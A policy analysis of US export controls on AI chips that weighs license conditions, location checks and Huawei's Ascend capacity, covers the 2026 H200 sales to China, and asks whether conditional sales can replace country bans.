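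That day Nvidia also said it would apply BIS's new remote access rules to its servers worldwide and create a team for national security and global intelligence (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to Tom's Hardware, three new executives, in charge of compliance, security, and intelligence, will report to the chief executive. They may have to stop sales that the chief executive wants, so they should also be able to go directly to the board's committee.

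These steps undercut the industry's earlier objections. Nvidia requires its own customers to use location checks, so it can't easily argue that the checks are infeasible or would alarm foreign customers too much. The requirement also covers neoclouds in countries like South Korea, where BIS generally has no export license through which it could require checks.

But the policy covers only neoclouds, and smugglers can avoid it by claiming to be another kind of buyer. In the Aperia and Super Micro cases, the buyers allegedly claimed they would use the servers themselves. Nvidia should require the checks of any foreign buyer with more than a few dozen data center chips, and make its server builders and distributors pass the requirement on to their customers.

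Nvidia can also relax its policy whenever the political pressure fades. BIS could prevent this for the sales it licenses by making Fleet Intelligence, or an equivalent, a condition of each license and requiring that failed checks be reported to BIS as well as Nvidia. Nvidia already gives the software away, so the condition would add little cost.

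## What importers can refuse, and Chinese chips as an alternative

Chipmakers warn that they will lose foreign sales if license conditions are strict. Whether they do depends on buyers' alternatives. Washington worries most that buyers will switch to Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, but they can also rent computing power or build less.

### When a buyer accepts conditions

A buyer that acts in its own interest accepts the conditions if:

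V − C > A

V is what the American chips are worth to the buyer over their working life, minus their price. C is what the buyer loses by meeting the conditions, including through paperwork, inspections, lost customers and delay. A is the value of the best alternative, minus its price. The buyer will therefore accept the conditions if C is less than V − A.

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur is planning a data center (the numbers are invented). American chips would be worth $500 million to it, the conditions would cost it $60 million, and Chinese chips would be worth $200 million. The company accepts the conditions because American chips would still be worth $440 million to it, more than the Chinese chips. The table shows how the decision changes with the alternative.

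| Case | Value of the Chinese chips | Conditions the company would bear | Decision if conditions cost $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $200 million | Up to $300 million | Accept |
| Chinese chips improve | $460 million | Up to $40 million | Refuse |
| They improve, but the company can get only a quarter of what it needs | $115 million | Up to $385 million | Accept |
| Starting case, but buying Chinese chips brings $150 million in American penalties | $50 million | Up to $450 million | Accept |

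Better Chinese chips change the company's decision only if it can get enough of them. Slow licensing can also change the decision. If delays raised the total cost of the conditions to $320 million, the company would choose Chinese chips even in the starting case.

A deal also has to satisfy BIS. If BIS insisted on terms that cost this company $350 million, the sale would not happen in the starting case. A country also does not have to use one supplier for everything. Its government can process its own records on 2,000 Huawei chips while private data centers buy from Nvidia, unless Washington makes the country choose between them.

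### How good the chips are

Researchers at DeepSeek concluded that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The 910C is no longer Huawei's best chip. Huawei announced in 2025 that its successor, the Ascend 950, would perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 8,000. About four and a half of them would match the arithmetic speed of one B200. The 950's main advantages over the 910C are in memory and in handling small number formats, which TPP doesn't measure.

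Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028, each with twice the computing power of the one before, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). On those figures, the 960 would roughly match Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, and the 970 would come close to Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024.

Software adds to the gap because most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and have to adapt and retest their programs to run them on Huawei's equivalent, CANN. The Straits Times reports that Chinese laboratories like DeepSeek still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic chips more for running the finished models. An Ascend chip is therefore a much better substitute for a ministry that wants to run an existing chatbot than for a company that wants to train a new one.

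Huawei argues that it can make up for weaker chips by linking as many as 100,000 of them. This works to some extent, but more chips need more power and space. That would matter less to a buyer in the Gulf, where energy is cheap, than to one in Singapore.

### How many Huawei can spare

In 2025, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025 (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025)). Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can make. By September 2026, it had raised the price of the 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, by 60%, citing a tight supply of components. US controls cut Chinese chipmakers off from the latest memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so Huawei has begun designing its own.

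DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia. Their combined TPP would be about 1.28 billion, almost the same as the 35,000 Blackwell-class chips that BIS approved for G42. Huawei would find it far harder to supply the planned campus on Batam. If the campus's 170,000 Nvidia chips are as fast as B200s, Huawei would need about 765,000 950DTs to match them, which is more than the number of 910Cs it planned to make in all of 2026.

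These comparisons count only arithmetic speed, and Huawei may have made more or fewer chips than it planned. But the shortfall is so large that Huawei could not supply several campuses of that size while Chinese customers are still waiting, even if it doubled its output.

### What Huawei has offered abroad

In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that Huawei's Ascend chips would power a national AI system, with 3,000 of them due by 2026. Her office soon retracted the remarks. Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. By then David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had already cited the announcement as a reason to repeal the Diffusion Rule.

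That summer, Huawei offered buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand a few thousand of its older 910B chips. Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market* reports that interest in the UAE was limited and nobody had signed a deal. Huawei had too few of its better 910C chips to sell, so it also offered remote access to the CloudMatrix 384, a system that uses 384 of them. According to the market research firm TrendForce, Saudi Arabia seemed more receptive, and the likely buyer was the government's data and AI authority.

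Egypt received a firmer offer in August 2026. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) describes Huawei's bid to supply 2,008 Ascend chips for government data centers within 12 months, including 1,408 of the 950 series for training. By then, nobody had confirmed a completed export of Ascend chips to any country. The whole order would equal only a few hundred top Nvidia chips, but the State Department tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

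Soon after China's president visited Cairo in September, Egypt announced a 200-megawatt AI data center built on Nvidia technology, according to Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*. The announced cost was $1 billion, which can't be the price of a full data center. At the 2025 ratio of 35,000 chips to 100 megawatts, the site would hold 70,000 chips, which alone would cost $1.75 billion at $25,000 each. Egypt has not said whether it rejected Huawei's bid, but it seems to have gained an American offer by considering a Chinese one. Egypt is in Country Group D:4, so the Nvidia chips should need licenses, and BIS can still attach conditions to them.

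By September 2026, Malaysia was again considering Huawei chips. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that the government was leaning toward Huawei's 910C for a project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). Nothing had been signed, and the number of chips was unclear. If Malaysia went ahead, it would be the first foreign government known to have openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

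Huawei has also considered selling its Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*) and was reportedly preparing to launch them in South Korea in late 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*). On November 30, it began renting clusters of Ascend 950s to customers outside China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Renting lets Huawei serve foreign customers while keeping the chips, and move the capacity back to Chinese customers when a contract ends.

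### The American warning

In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips could break US export law, even outside the United States. It soon dropped the phrase "anywhere in the world" from its announcement but kept the warning.

Huawei is on the Entity List, so a foreign factory that uses American tools to make advanced chips for it generally needs a US license. BIS presumes that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were made without one. Anyone who knowingly buys, uses or services a product made in violation of the rules can also violate them. The same argument would cover the Ascend 950 if American tools helped make it.

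No government has openly ignored the warning, and BIS would find it hard to fine a ministry in Kuala Lumpur. But Malaysian companies have needed licenses for Nvidia chips since November 2026, so BIS could more simply refuse licenses to any company that installs Ascends. It hasn't announced such a policy, but a cautious buyer would allow for the possibility, as in the last row of the invented example.

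Obeying the warning also has risks. China's commerce ministry responded in 2025 that anyone helping to enforce it might be breaking Chinese law. A telecommunications company with business in both countries could face penalties from either.

### China's draft export controls

A buyer that switches to Chinese technology may also face Chinese export controls. On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control catalog. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require permission to export the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026)).

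The catalog covers technology, such as designs and know-how, so it would probably not stop Huawei from shipping a finished server. But its AI entries include technologies for models, agents and computing clusters, so help with setting up a large cluster might need approval. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft also covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access to them over the internet.

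That distinction is awkward for a government that wants AI under its own control. A Malaysian ministry could keep sending questions to a model in China, but the Chinese developer might need permission to install the same model on the ministry's servers. But AsiaOne reports that the draft exempts technology made public through open-source releases, so DeepSeek's published models would presumably be exempt.

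The draft also lists technology for designing AI chips whose parts sit side by side or in stacks, which would make it harder for a foreign partner to learn these design methods. Companies already have to register some technology transfers in advance, even though the list is not final (EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026)). Buyers therefore can't assume that Chinese supply comes without export conditions.

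### What else importers can bargain with

An importer may have something the United States wants more than strict chip conditions. The clearest case is the UAE, which has capital, energy, and diplomatic and military influence, according to Just Security. In July 2026, the UAE got G42 exempted from licensing without visibly conceding anything on its relations with China or Russia. Huawei's offers can hardly explain the exemption, because the UAE had shown so little interest in them.

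The main things an importer can offer are:

- **Capital.** Gulf funds can pay for data centers in the United States or buy stakes in American AI companies.
- **Energy and sites.** A country with spare power and quick permits can put chips to work sooner.
- **Military cooperation.** Bases, intelligence and support in a war can matter more to the White House than an inspection clause.
- **Business with China.** Lawfare suggests asking Gulf governments to replace Chinese cloud services, such as the Tencent service behind an Emirati government platform, and to limit investment in Chinese AI companies. A buyer can charge for such concessions.

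Renting chips abroad helps some buyers more than others. A startup in Jakarta can train its model in a Texas data center, where the chips need no export license. That doesn't work for a ministry that must keep its records at home or a data center company that rents out its own chips. Some investors are also diversifying. MGX has backed a data center near Paris for the French company Mistral. The project reduces dependence on American cloud companies but not on American chips, because Nvidia is also a partner.

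Several things weaken an importer's position. The war with Iran has made building in the Gulf riskier and more expensive. Just Security also cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI workers were educated there, compared with more than half in Singapore and Saudi Arabia, so many of them could leave. As long as American chips are scarce, a buyer that refuses the terms may just lose the chips to another country.

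Malaysia's main weakness is the data center investment it has already attracted, nearly $100 billion since 2021 (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The proposed Huawei project is worth about half a percent of that. In November 2026, when investors were expecting US controls, banks halted about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). An operator's bargaining position also weakens as construction continues and interest adds up.

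The Malaysian government mostly cooperated. Its trade minister said operators wanting American chips had to follow American rules, and that the ministry would pass the requirements on to all 117 approved data center projects (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). A week later, Malaysia urged data centers to cut ties with seven companies that the United States had just put on the Entity List (Goh (2026), in *US AI chip blacklist*).

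A buyer's position improves after delivery, unless its chips need the expiring authorizations that some researchers propose.

### Objections to outside monitoring

Governments object to monitoring over secrecy and control much more than price. A location registry lets a foreign government see where a country's most valuable computers are. Inspectors may need to enter buildings that hold tax records or police files. Customer reports can reveal which local companies and agencies are developing AI. A remote off-switch would be the most intrusive, because officials in Washington could decide whether a public service keeps running.

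Malaysia's interest in Huawei is only indirect evidence that some of these concerns are real. The state-linked company Telekom Malaysia would run the national AI project, which is meant to keep sensitive government information inside the country (Telecompaper, *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*). Bloomberg's source said the government regarded the choice as purely commercial, according to a Ukrainian version of the report (Сизов, 2026, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*). None of these reports says that Malaysia objected to location checks.

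Buying from Huawei would free Telekom Malaysia from American inspectors but make it dependent on Huawei for updates and spare parts. A government that wants real independence would have to be able to repair the servers and replace the software itself, whoever made the chips.

Monitoring also causes resentment when information goes only one way. Teoh reports that Singapore's authorities said in November 2026 that they had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States during their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. If BIS promised to share warnings about missing chips within a few days, the host government would have a reason to want the monitoring.

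### The conditions buyers mind least

Buyers are likely to resist some conditions far more than others. The ratings in the table are estimates, and the costs are for a Malaysian data center with 10,000 H100s.

| Condition | What the buyer gives up | Likely resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Location check that identifies the country | At most about $125,000 a year | Low |
| Inventory checked by a local auditor | Some staff time | Low |
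| Visits by American officers | Control over who enters the building | Moderate, and higher at ministries |
| Limits on Chinese customers | Up to $110 million a year in rent | High |
| American power to stop the chips | Control over whether they run | Very high |

The $110 million figure assumes that the chips are always rented, at $2.50 an hour, and that half the revenue comes from Chinese customers. Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's data center capacity serves the Chinese market. The actual loss should be smaller, because section 744.24 exempts recommender systems and usually permits small rentals, and the data center could find other customers. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to 49% of their services, so some have already had to limit it. Even a loss of $5 million a year would be 40 times the cost of the location check.

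Public evidence is stronger for the top of the table than for the bottom. G42 and Humain accepted security and reporting duties. No government has had to decide whether to accept an off-switch in AI chips, but China's reaction to a possible one in the H20 suggests how others might respond.

Buyers also value certainty highly. The Malaysian bankers expected their deals to stay on hold for up to six months, until Washington clarified its rules. BIS could publish its standard terms and decide on applications by a deadline, which would reduce this uncertainty without weakening any safeguard.

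### Whether strict terms send buyers to China

US officials disagreed about Huawei's foreign offers from the start. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), some wanted to approve the Gulf sales quickly, before Huawei could lock in customers and later ship them larger volumes. Others argued that Nvidia's dominance let Washington demand stronger security from data centers abroad.

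The case for speed is that a customer that builds its software and trains its engineers around Ascends may stay with Huawei for its next purchase, when Huawei has more and better chips to sell. The small Egyptian bid could be a first step toward this. Huawei's lack of foreign sales so far may also be partly due to American sales. If BIS had refused Humain any chips in 2025, Saudi Arabia might have bought from Huawei.

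The present evidence better supports the case for strict terms. Huawei doesn't have enough chips for its Chinese customers, so it can't offer a large foreign buyer a comparable amount of computing. Malaysia began leaning toward Huawei while its companies could still buy Nvidia chips without a license, so strict American conditions can't have been the main reason. Once a license was required, Malaysia told its data centers to comply.

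BIS can therefore set demanding conditions on large commercial purchases, where Huawei can't yet compete. It has less leverage over small government projects, because a few thousand Ascend chips could meet the needs of a ministry that cares more about control than speed, and Huawei could probably supply them. If the United States lost a few such projects, it would give up little computing power, but Huawei would gain customers it could cite when selling to others.

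Four figures would show whether this is changing:

- **Ascend chips delivered abroad each year.** Even 100,000 of the 950DTs would equal only about 22,000 B200s, less than G42's 2025 allocation. Several times that number would make Huawei a serious alternative.
- **Huawei's prices and waiting times in China.** If both fell while output rose, Huawei would have chips to spare for export. The 60% price increase suggests the opposite.
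- **The cost of running the same model on both companies' chips.** It should include power, repairs and the work of adapting software. A buyer cares about this more than about TPP.
- **Buyers that turned down American terms, and what they bought instead.** Only BIS is in a position to collect this figure. It could ask every company that withdraws an application for its reasons and publish yearly totals without naming anyone.

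The last figure would be the most useful, because a buyer may choose Huawei for price or political reasons unrelated to US conditions. If 50 companies withdrew their applications in a year and 40 of them bought Huawei's Ascend chips, BIS would have good reason to relax its terms. If most of the 50 waited and reapplied, the threat to buy Chinese chips was mostly a bluff.

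## Whether conditions can replace country bans

Most commercial buyers will probably accept conditions to get American chips. BIS also has to decide whether selling with conditions is as safe as not selling. If it is, the United States could stop refusing sales to whole countries and judge each buyer by what it can prove.

### The argument and its premises

The argument for replacing bans has four premises and a conclusion:

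1. A ban on a country stops many buyers who would do no harm.
2. The harm comes from particular users and uses.
3. Safeguards can tell those users and uses from the rest.
4. BIS can catch a breach and punish it in time.
5. Conditional sales therefore give the same security as a ban at a lower cost.

Country bans stop harmless buyers. A children's hospital in Shanghai that wants Blackwell chips to read scans gets the same refusal as a missile laboratory.

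The harm may not come only from particular users. If Tencent moves its advertising system to new H200s, it frees older chips for other work, so even a harmless sale adds to China's total computing power. In its January 2026 rule on H200 sales, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants the conditions to help keep the destination's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply. Checks on individual users cannot ensure that. Total computing power can matter in friendly countries too. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated in 2025 that more than about 400,000 H100 equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build frontier-scale data centers.

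Safeguards can show a chip's location fairly well, its user less well and its purpose poorly. Application paperwork may show very little. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low", so the rating can't help BIS choose between buyers.

The weakest premise is that breaches will be caught and punished. BIS has few inspectors, and a smuggled chip keeps working while prosecutors prepare their case. Feldgoise told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling would be impossible and that enforcement aims to disrupt the large rings. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider the threat of cutting off future licenses the best tool for making buyers comply, but it does little to deter a shell company that plans a single order.

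### Comparing conditions with a ban

The conclusion is about quantities, so a simple formula helps to test it:

leakage under conditions = chips sold × share someone tries to misuse × chance that an attempt succeeds

BIS would compare the result with the number of chips that smugglers obtain under a ban. Suppose a country would buy 300,000 chips a year under conditions, and someone tries to misuse 10% of them by smuggling them out or renting them to forbidden customers. Under a ban, smugglers would still get 12,000 chips a year to the same users by other routes. (All these numbers are invented.)

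An attempt succeeds unless BIS both detects it and stops it:

chance of success = 1 − (chance of detection × chance that BIS then stops the misuse)

| Enforcement | Chance of detection | Chance that BIS then stops it | Chance of success | Chips misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few checks, little action | 10% | 5% | 99.5% | 29,850 |
| Good checks, little action | 90% | 5% | 95.5% | 28,650 |
| Few checks, firm action | 10% | 80% | 92% | 27,600 |
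| Good checks, firm action | 90% | 80% | 28% | 8,400 |

Raising detection from 10% to 90% saves only 1,200 chips if BIS rarely acts on what it learns, but 19,200 if it usually acts. Conditions do better than the ban only when checks are good and BIS acts firmly on the results.

BIS can stop some forms of misuse more often than others. A data center can cut off a forbidden tenant in minutes, but BIS usually can't recover a server once it is in Shenzhen, so a penalty can only deter the next attempt. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, gives an asking price in mainland China of more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s. If the smuggler's profit on that sale is $500,000 and the chance of punishment is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $4.5 million for smuggling to lose money on average. BIS's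 largest fine for a $900,000 sale would be $1.8 million, which would be enough only if the chance of paying it were above about 22%, and a shell company might never pay it.

Effective penalties would also reduce the share of chips that anyone tries to misuse. If that share fell from 10% to 4%, the figure in the last row would drop from 8,400 chips to 3,360.

Two other effects favor the ban. Some of the old smuggling might continue alongside the new sales. If half of it did, the last row would rise to 14,400 chips, which is worse than the ban. Leakage also grows with sales. At the same rates, sales of one million chips a year would leak 28,000, so large sales need a cap as well as conditions.

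The formula leaves out the benefits of the sales. In every row, 270,000 chips go to buyers who never try to misuse them, and a government might reasonably accept a little more leakage to allow those sales.

### The January 2026 rule

China is the clearest case of conditions replacing a near-ban. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the sales. BIS's rule, which took effect on January 15, 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and weaker chips.

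| Subject | What the exporter has to show or promise | Where most of the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | An independent American laboratory confirms the specifications of a sample from every shipment | United States |
| Volume | Total computing power sent to China and Macau is at most half of what US customers have received in the same product | United States |
| American supply | The sale won't delay US orders or take factory capacity from them | United States and chip factories abroad |
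| End users | No military, intelligence or weapons program will use the chips, even remotely | China |
| Customers | The buyer screens its customers, and the exporter lists remote users in China and seven other places | China |
| Trained models | A cloud provider won't pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission | China |
| Security | The exporter describes how the buyer protects the building | China |

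The conditions that BIS can check most easily protect American customers and limit the number of chips exported. BIS depends mainly on Chinese companies to check who uses the chips. The published rule requires no location check, regular inventory or other chip-level safeguard, although BIS could add one to an individual license.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through American territory first. The laboratory tests them there, and customs collects a 25% tariff. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the tariff covers two narrow bands of performance, which fit the H200 and the MI325X. It exempts chips for American data centers and several other domestic uses, but applies to chips passing through to any foreign buyer, not just Chinese ones.

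The tariff, which comes to $6,250 on an H200 valued at $25,000, is not a safeguard because it does nothing to show who uses the chip. It also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales.

The rule keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad. Tencent therefore has a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Shenzhen than in Johor, where American officers could probably inspect them more easily.

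### What reached China

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of records that BIS normally keeps confidential. According to Inquisitr, companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, or 26%. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and BYD, a carmaker, 4,000.

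Far fewer H200s seem to have arrived. In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing was limiting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*) reported the first deliveries in August and said that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

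Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments without explaining why.

Reuters' sources also said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because that many chips would cost about $15 billion. Nvidia may not have counted some deliveries as revenue yet, or the sources may be wrong. A regular inventory would have shown how many chips were there, but a delay check would not have, because chips in storage can't respond to it.

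The rule is a poor test of whether conditions prevent misuse, because Beijing did more than BIS's terms to limit the number of chips in use. The sales also did not undercut the unofficial market, since the asking price for an H200 server roughly tripled in a year.

### What critics and defenders said

At a House hearing in January, lawmakers and expert witnesses warned that more American chips could greatly advance Beijing's AI and military ambitions, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Congress to reverse the policy allowing H200 sales. Kessler argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement that controls should change with technology and that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry.

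The administration also argued that the chips were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The H200 is older than Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but Reuters reported in November that Chinese chips had yet to match it. The comparison with Chinese chips matters more to a buyer in China.

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together account for 31% of the approved chips in the license records, and all four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had conducted a serious security review. However, the Defense Department added some buyers to the list only after Commerce had approved their licenses.

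Representative Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said that Nvidia's applications also named two suspected smuggling fronts, Maginfra and New Matrix. The New York Times had found both companies' offices empty. Mast did not say that BIS had approved sales to them. If it did, the customer checks failed at a basic level, since an office visit would have raised doubts.

Nvidia replied that the reviews took more than half a year and led to strict conditions and limited volumes. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, noted that BIS had approved only about one chip in four. This rate shows that BIS limited the total, but not that it chose the safer buyers. In late November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)).

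### Partners, diversion risks and rivals

Conditions are easiest to enforce in close partner countries. Their governments can admit inspectors and arrest smugglers, and their companies have a reason to comply because they want to buy the next generation of chips. BIS seldom bans sales to these countries anyway, so the alternative to a conditional sale is often an unconditional one, as G42's exemption shows.

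The remaining danger is the number of chips exported. At 2.5 H100s per chip, the 35,000 chips that BIS approved for G42 in 2025 equal about 87,500 H100s. The earlier preliminary agreement would have given G42 100,000 chips a year, or about 500,000 H100 equivalents over two years, which exceeds the level that worried Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. Guards and location checks would not have reduced that total, so such a deal also needs a cap on the number of chips.

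For countries with a diversion risk, such as Malaysia, the main harm occurs when chips leave the country or forbidden customers rent them. Location checks can detect chips that leave, and customer checks can limit forbidden rentals. A complete ban would hurt many honest companies, while smugglers could move to a country without one. Conditions can therefore replace a ban for established buyers, but BIS should still refuse a large first order from an unknown company. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think better export laws and enforcement matter most in Southeast Asia. In the invented example, too, good checks achieved little until someone acted on them.

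License conditions are least able to replace a ban when the buyer's country is a rival. A chip in Shenzhen can pass every location check while its owner uses it in ways BIS wants to prevent. American inspectors need Beijing's permission to visit, and a Chinese company can't easily refuse its government. Threatening to stop deliveries is also less effective when Beijing is already limiting imports.

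If the harm is China's total computing power, every chip sold there counts as leakage. The 879,868 approved chips would have provided at least a third more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If only military use counts, the leakage could be much smaller, but BIS has no reliable way to measure it.

Better hardware might eventually help conditions replace country bans. Aarne and Petrie expect that existing commercial security designs would not be good enough for agreements between rival states. They suggest that the rivals design the hardware together, or that each bloc supply its own guarantee processor, with the device locking if the two disagree. Both sides would still need to trust the enclosure, and nobody has built such a system.

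The best argument for selling to a rival now is that a limited number of older chips keeps the rival's developers using American software and brings revenue to American companies. But the protection in such sales comes from the limits on performance and quantity, not from the buyer's promises. Renting out access to chips may serve the same purpose more safely. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy see benefits in keeping Chinese customers dependent on foreign cloud services, whose providers can cut them off.

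### Conditions as a pretext

Critics fear that officials will first decide to sell and then write conditions to make the decision look safe. The H200 policy developed in that order, with Trump announcing it in December and BIS issuing its rule in January.

*Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites three people who told The Information that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, led the campaign for sales to China and spoke with government officials several times a day.

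These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, and BIS says that several agencies take part in its decisions. But the fear doesn't depend on officials having acted in bad faith in this case. Outsiders can easily see when a ban ends, but they may not notice if officials weaken secret conditions one license at a time. Officials can still say that every sale was subject to strict terms.

The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licenses and would write important security requirements from the H200 rule into law, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). BIS could publish how many applications it refused each year for failing each condition. If the number were always zero, the conditions would probably be a formality.

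### Bans that leak

Supporters of conditions reply that a ban also can't be relied on unless someone verifies where the chips go. BIS can't measure the smuggling it misses, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is hidden. If the roughly 157,000 chips in indictments and news reports were half the total, smugglers would have diverted about 314,000. If they were a tenth, the total would be about 1.6 million, so the security a ban provides is uncertain by the same factor of five.

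Smuggling is a strong objection to relying on a ban alone, but a much weaker argument for selling to the banned country, because smuggled chips reach China through places where American companies are allowed to sell. BIS can keep refusing advanced chips to China while requiring location checks and inspections in Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE, which would reduce smuggling into China.
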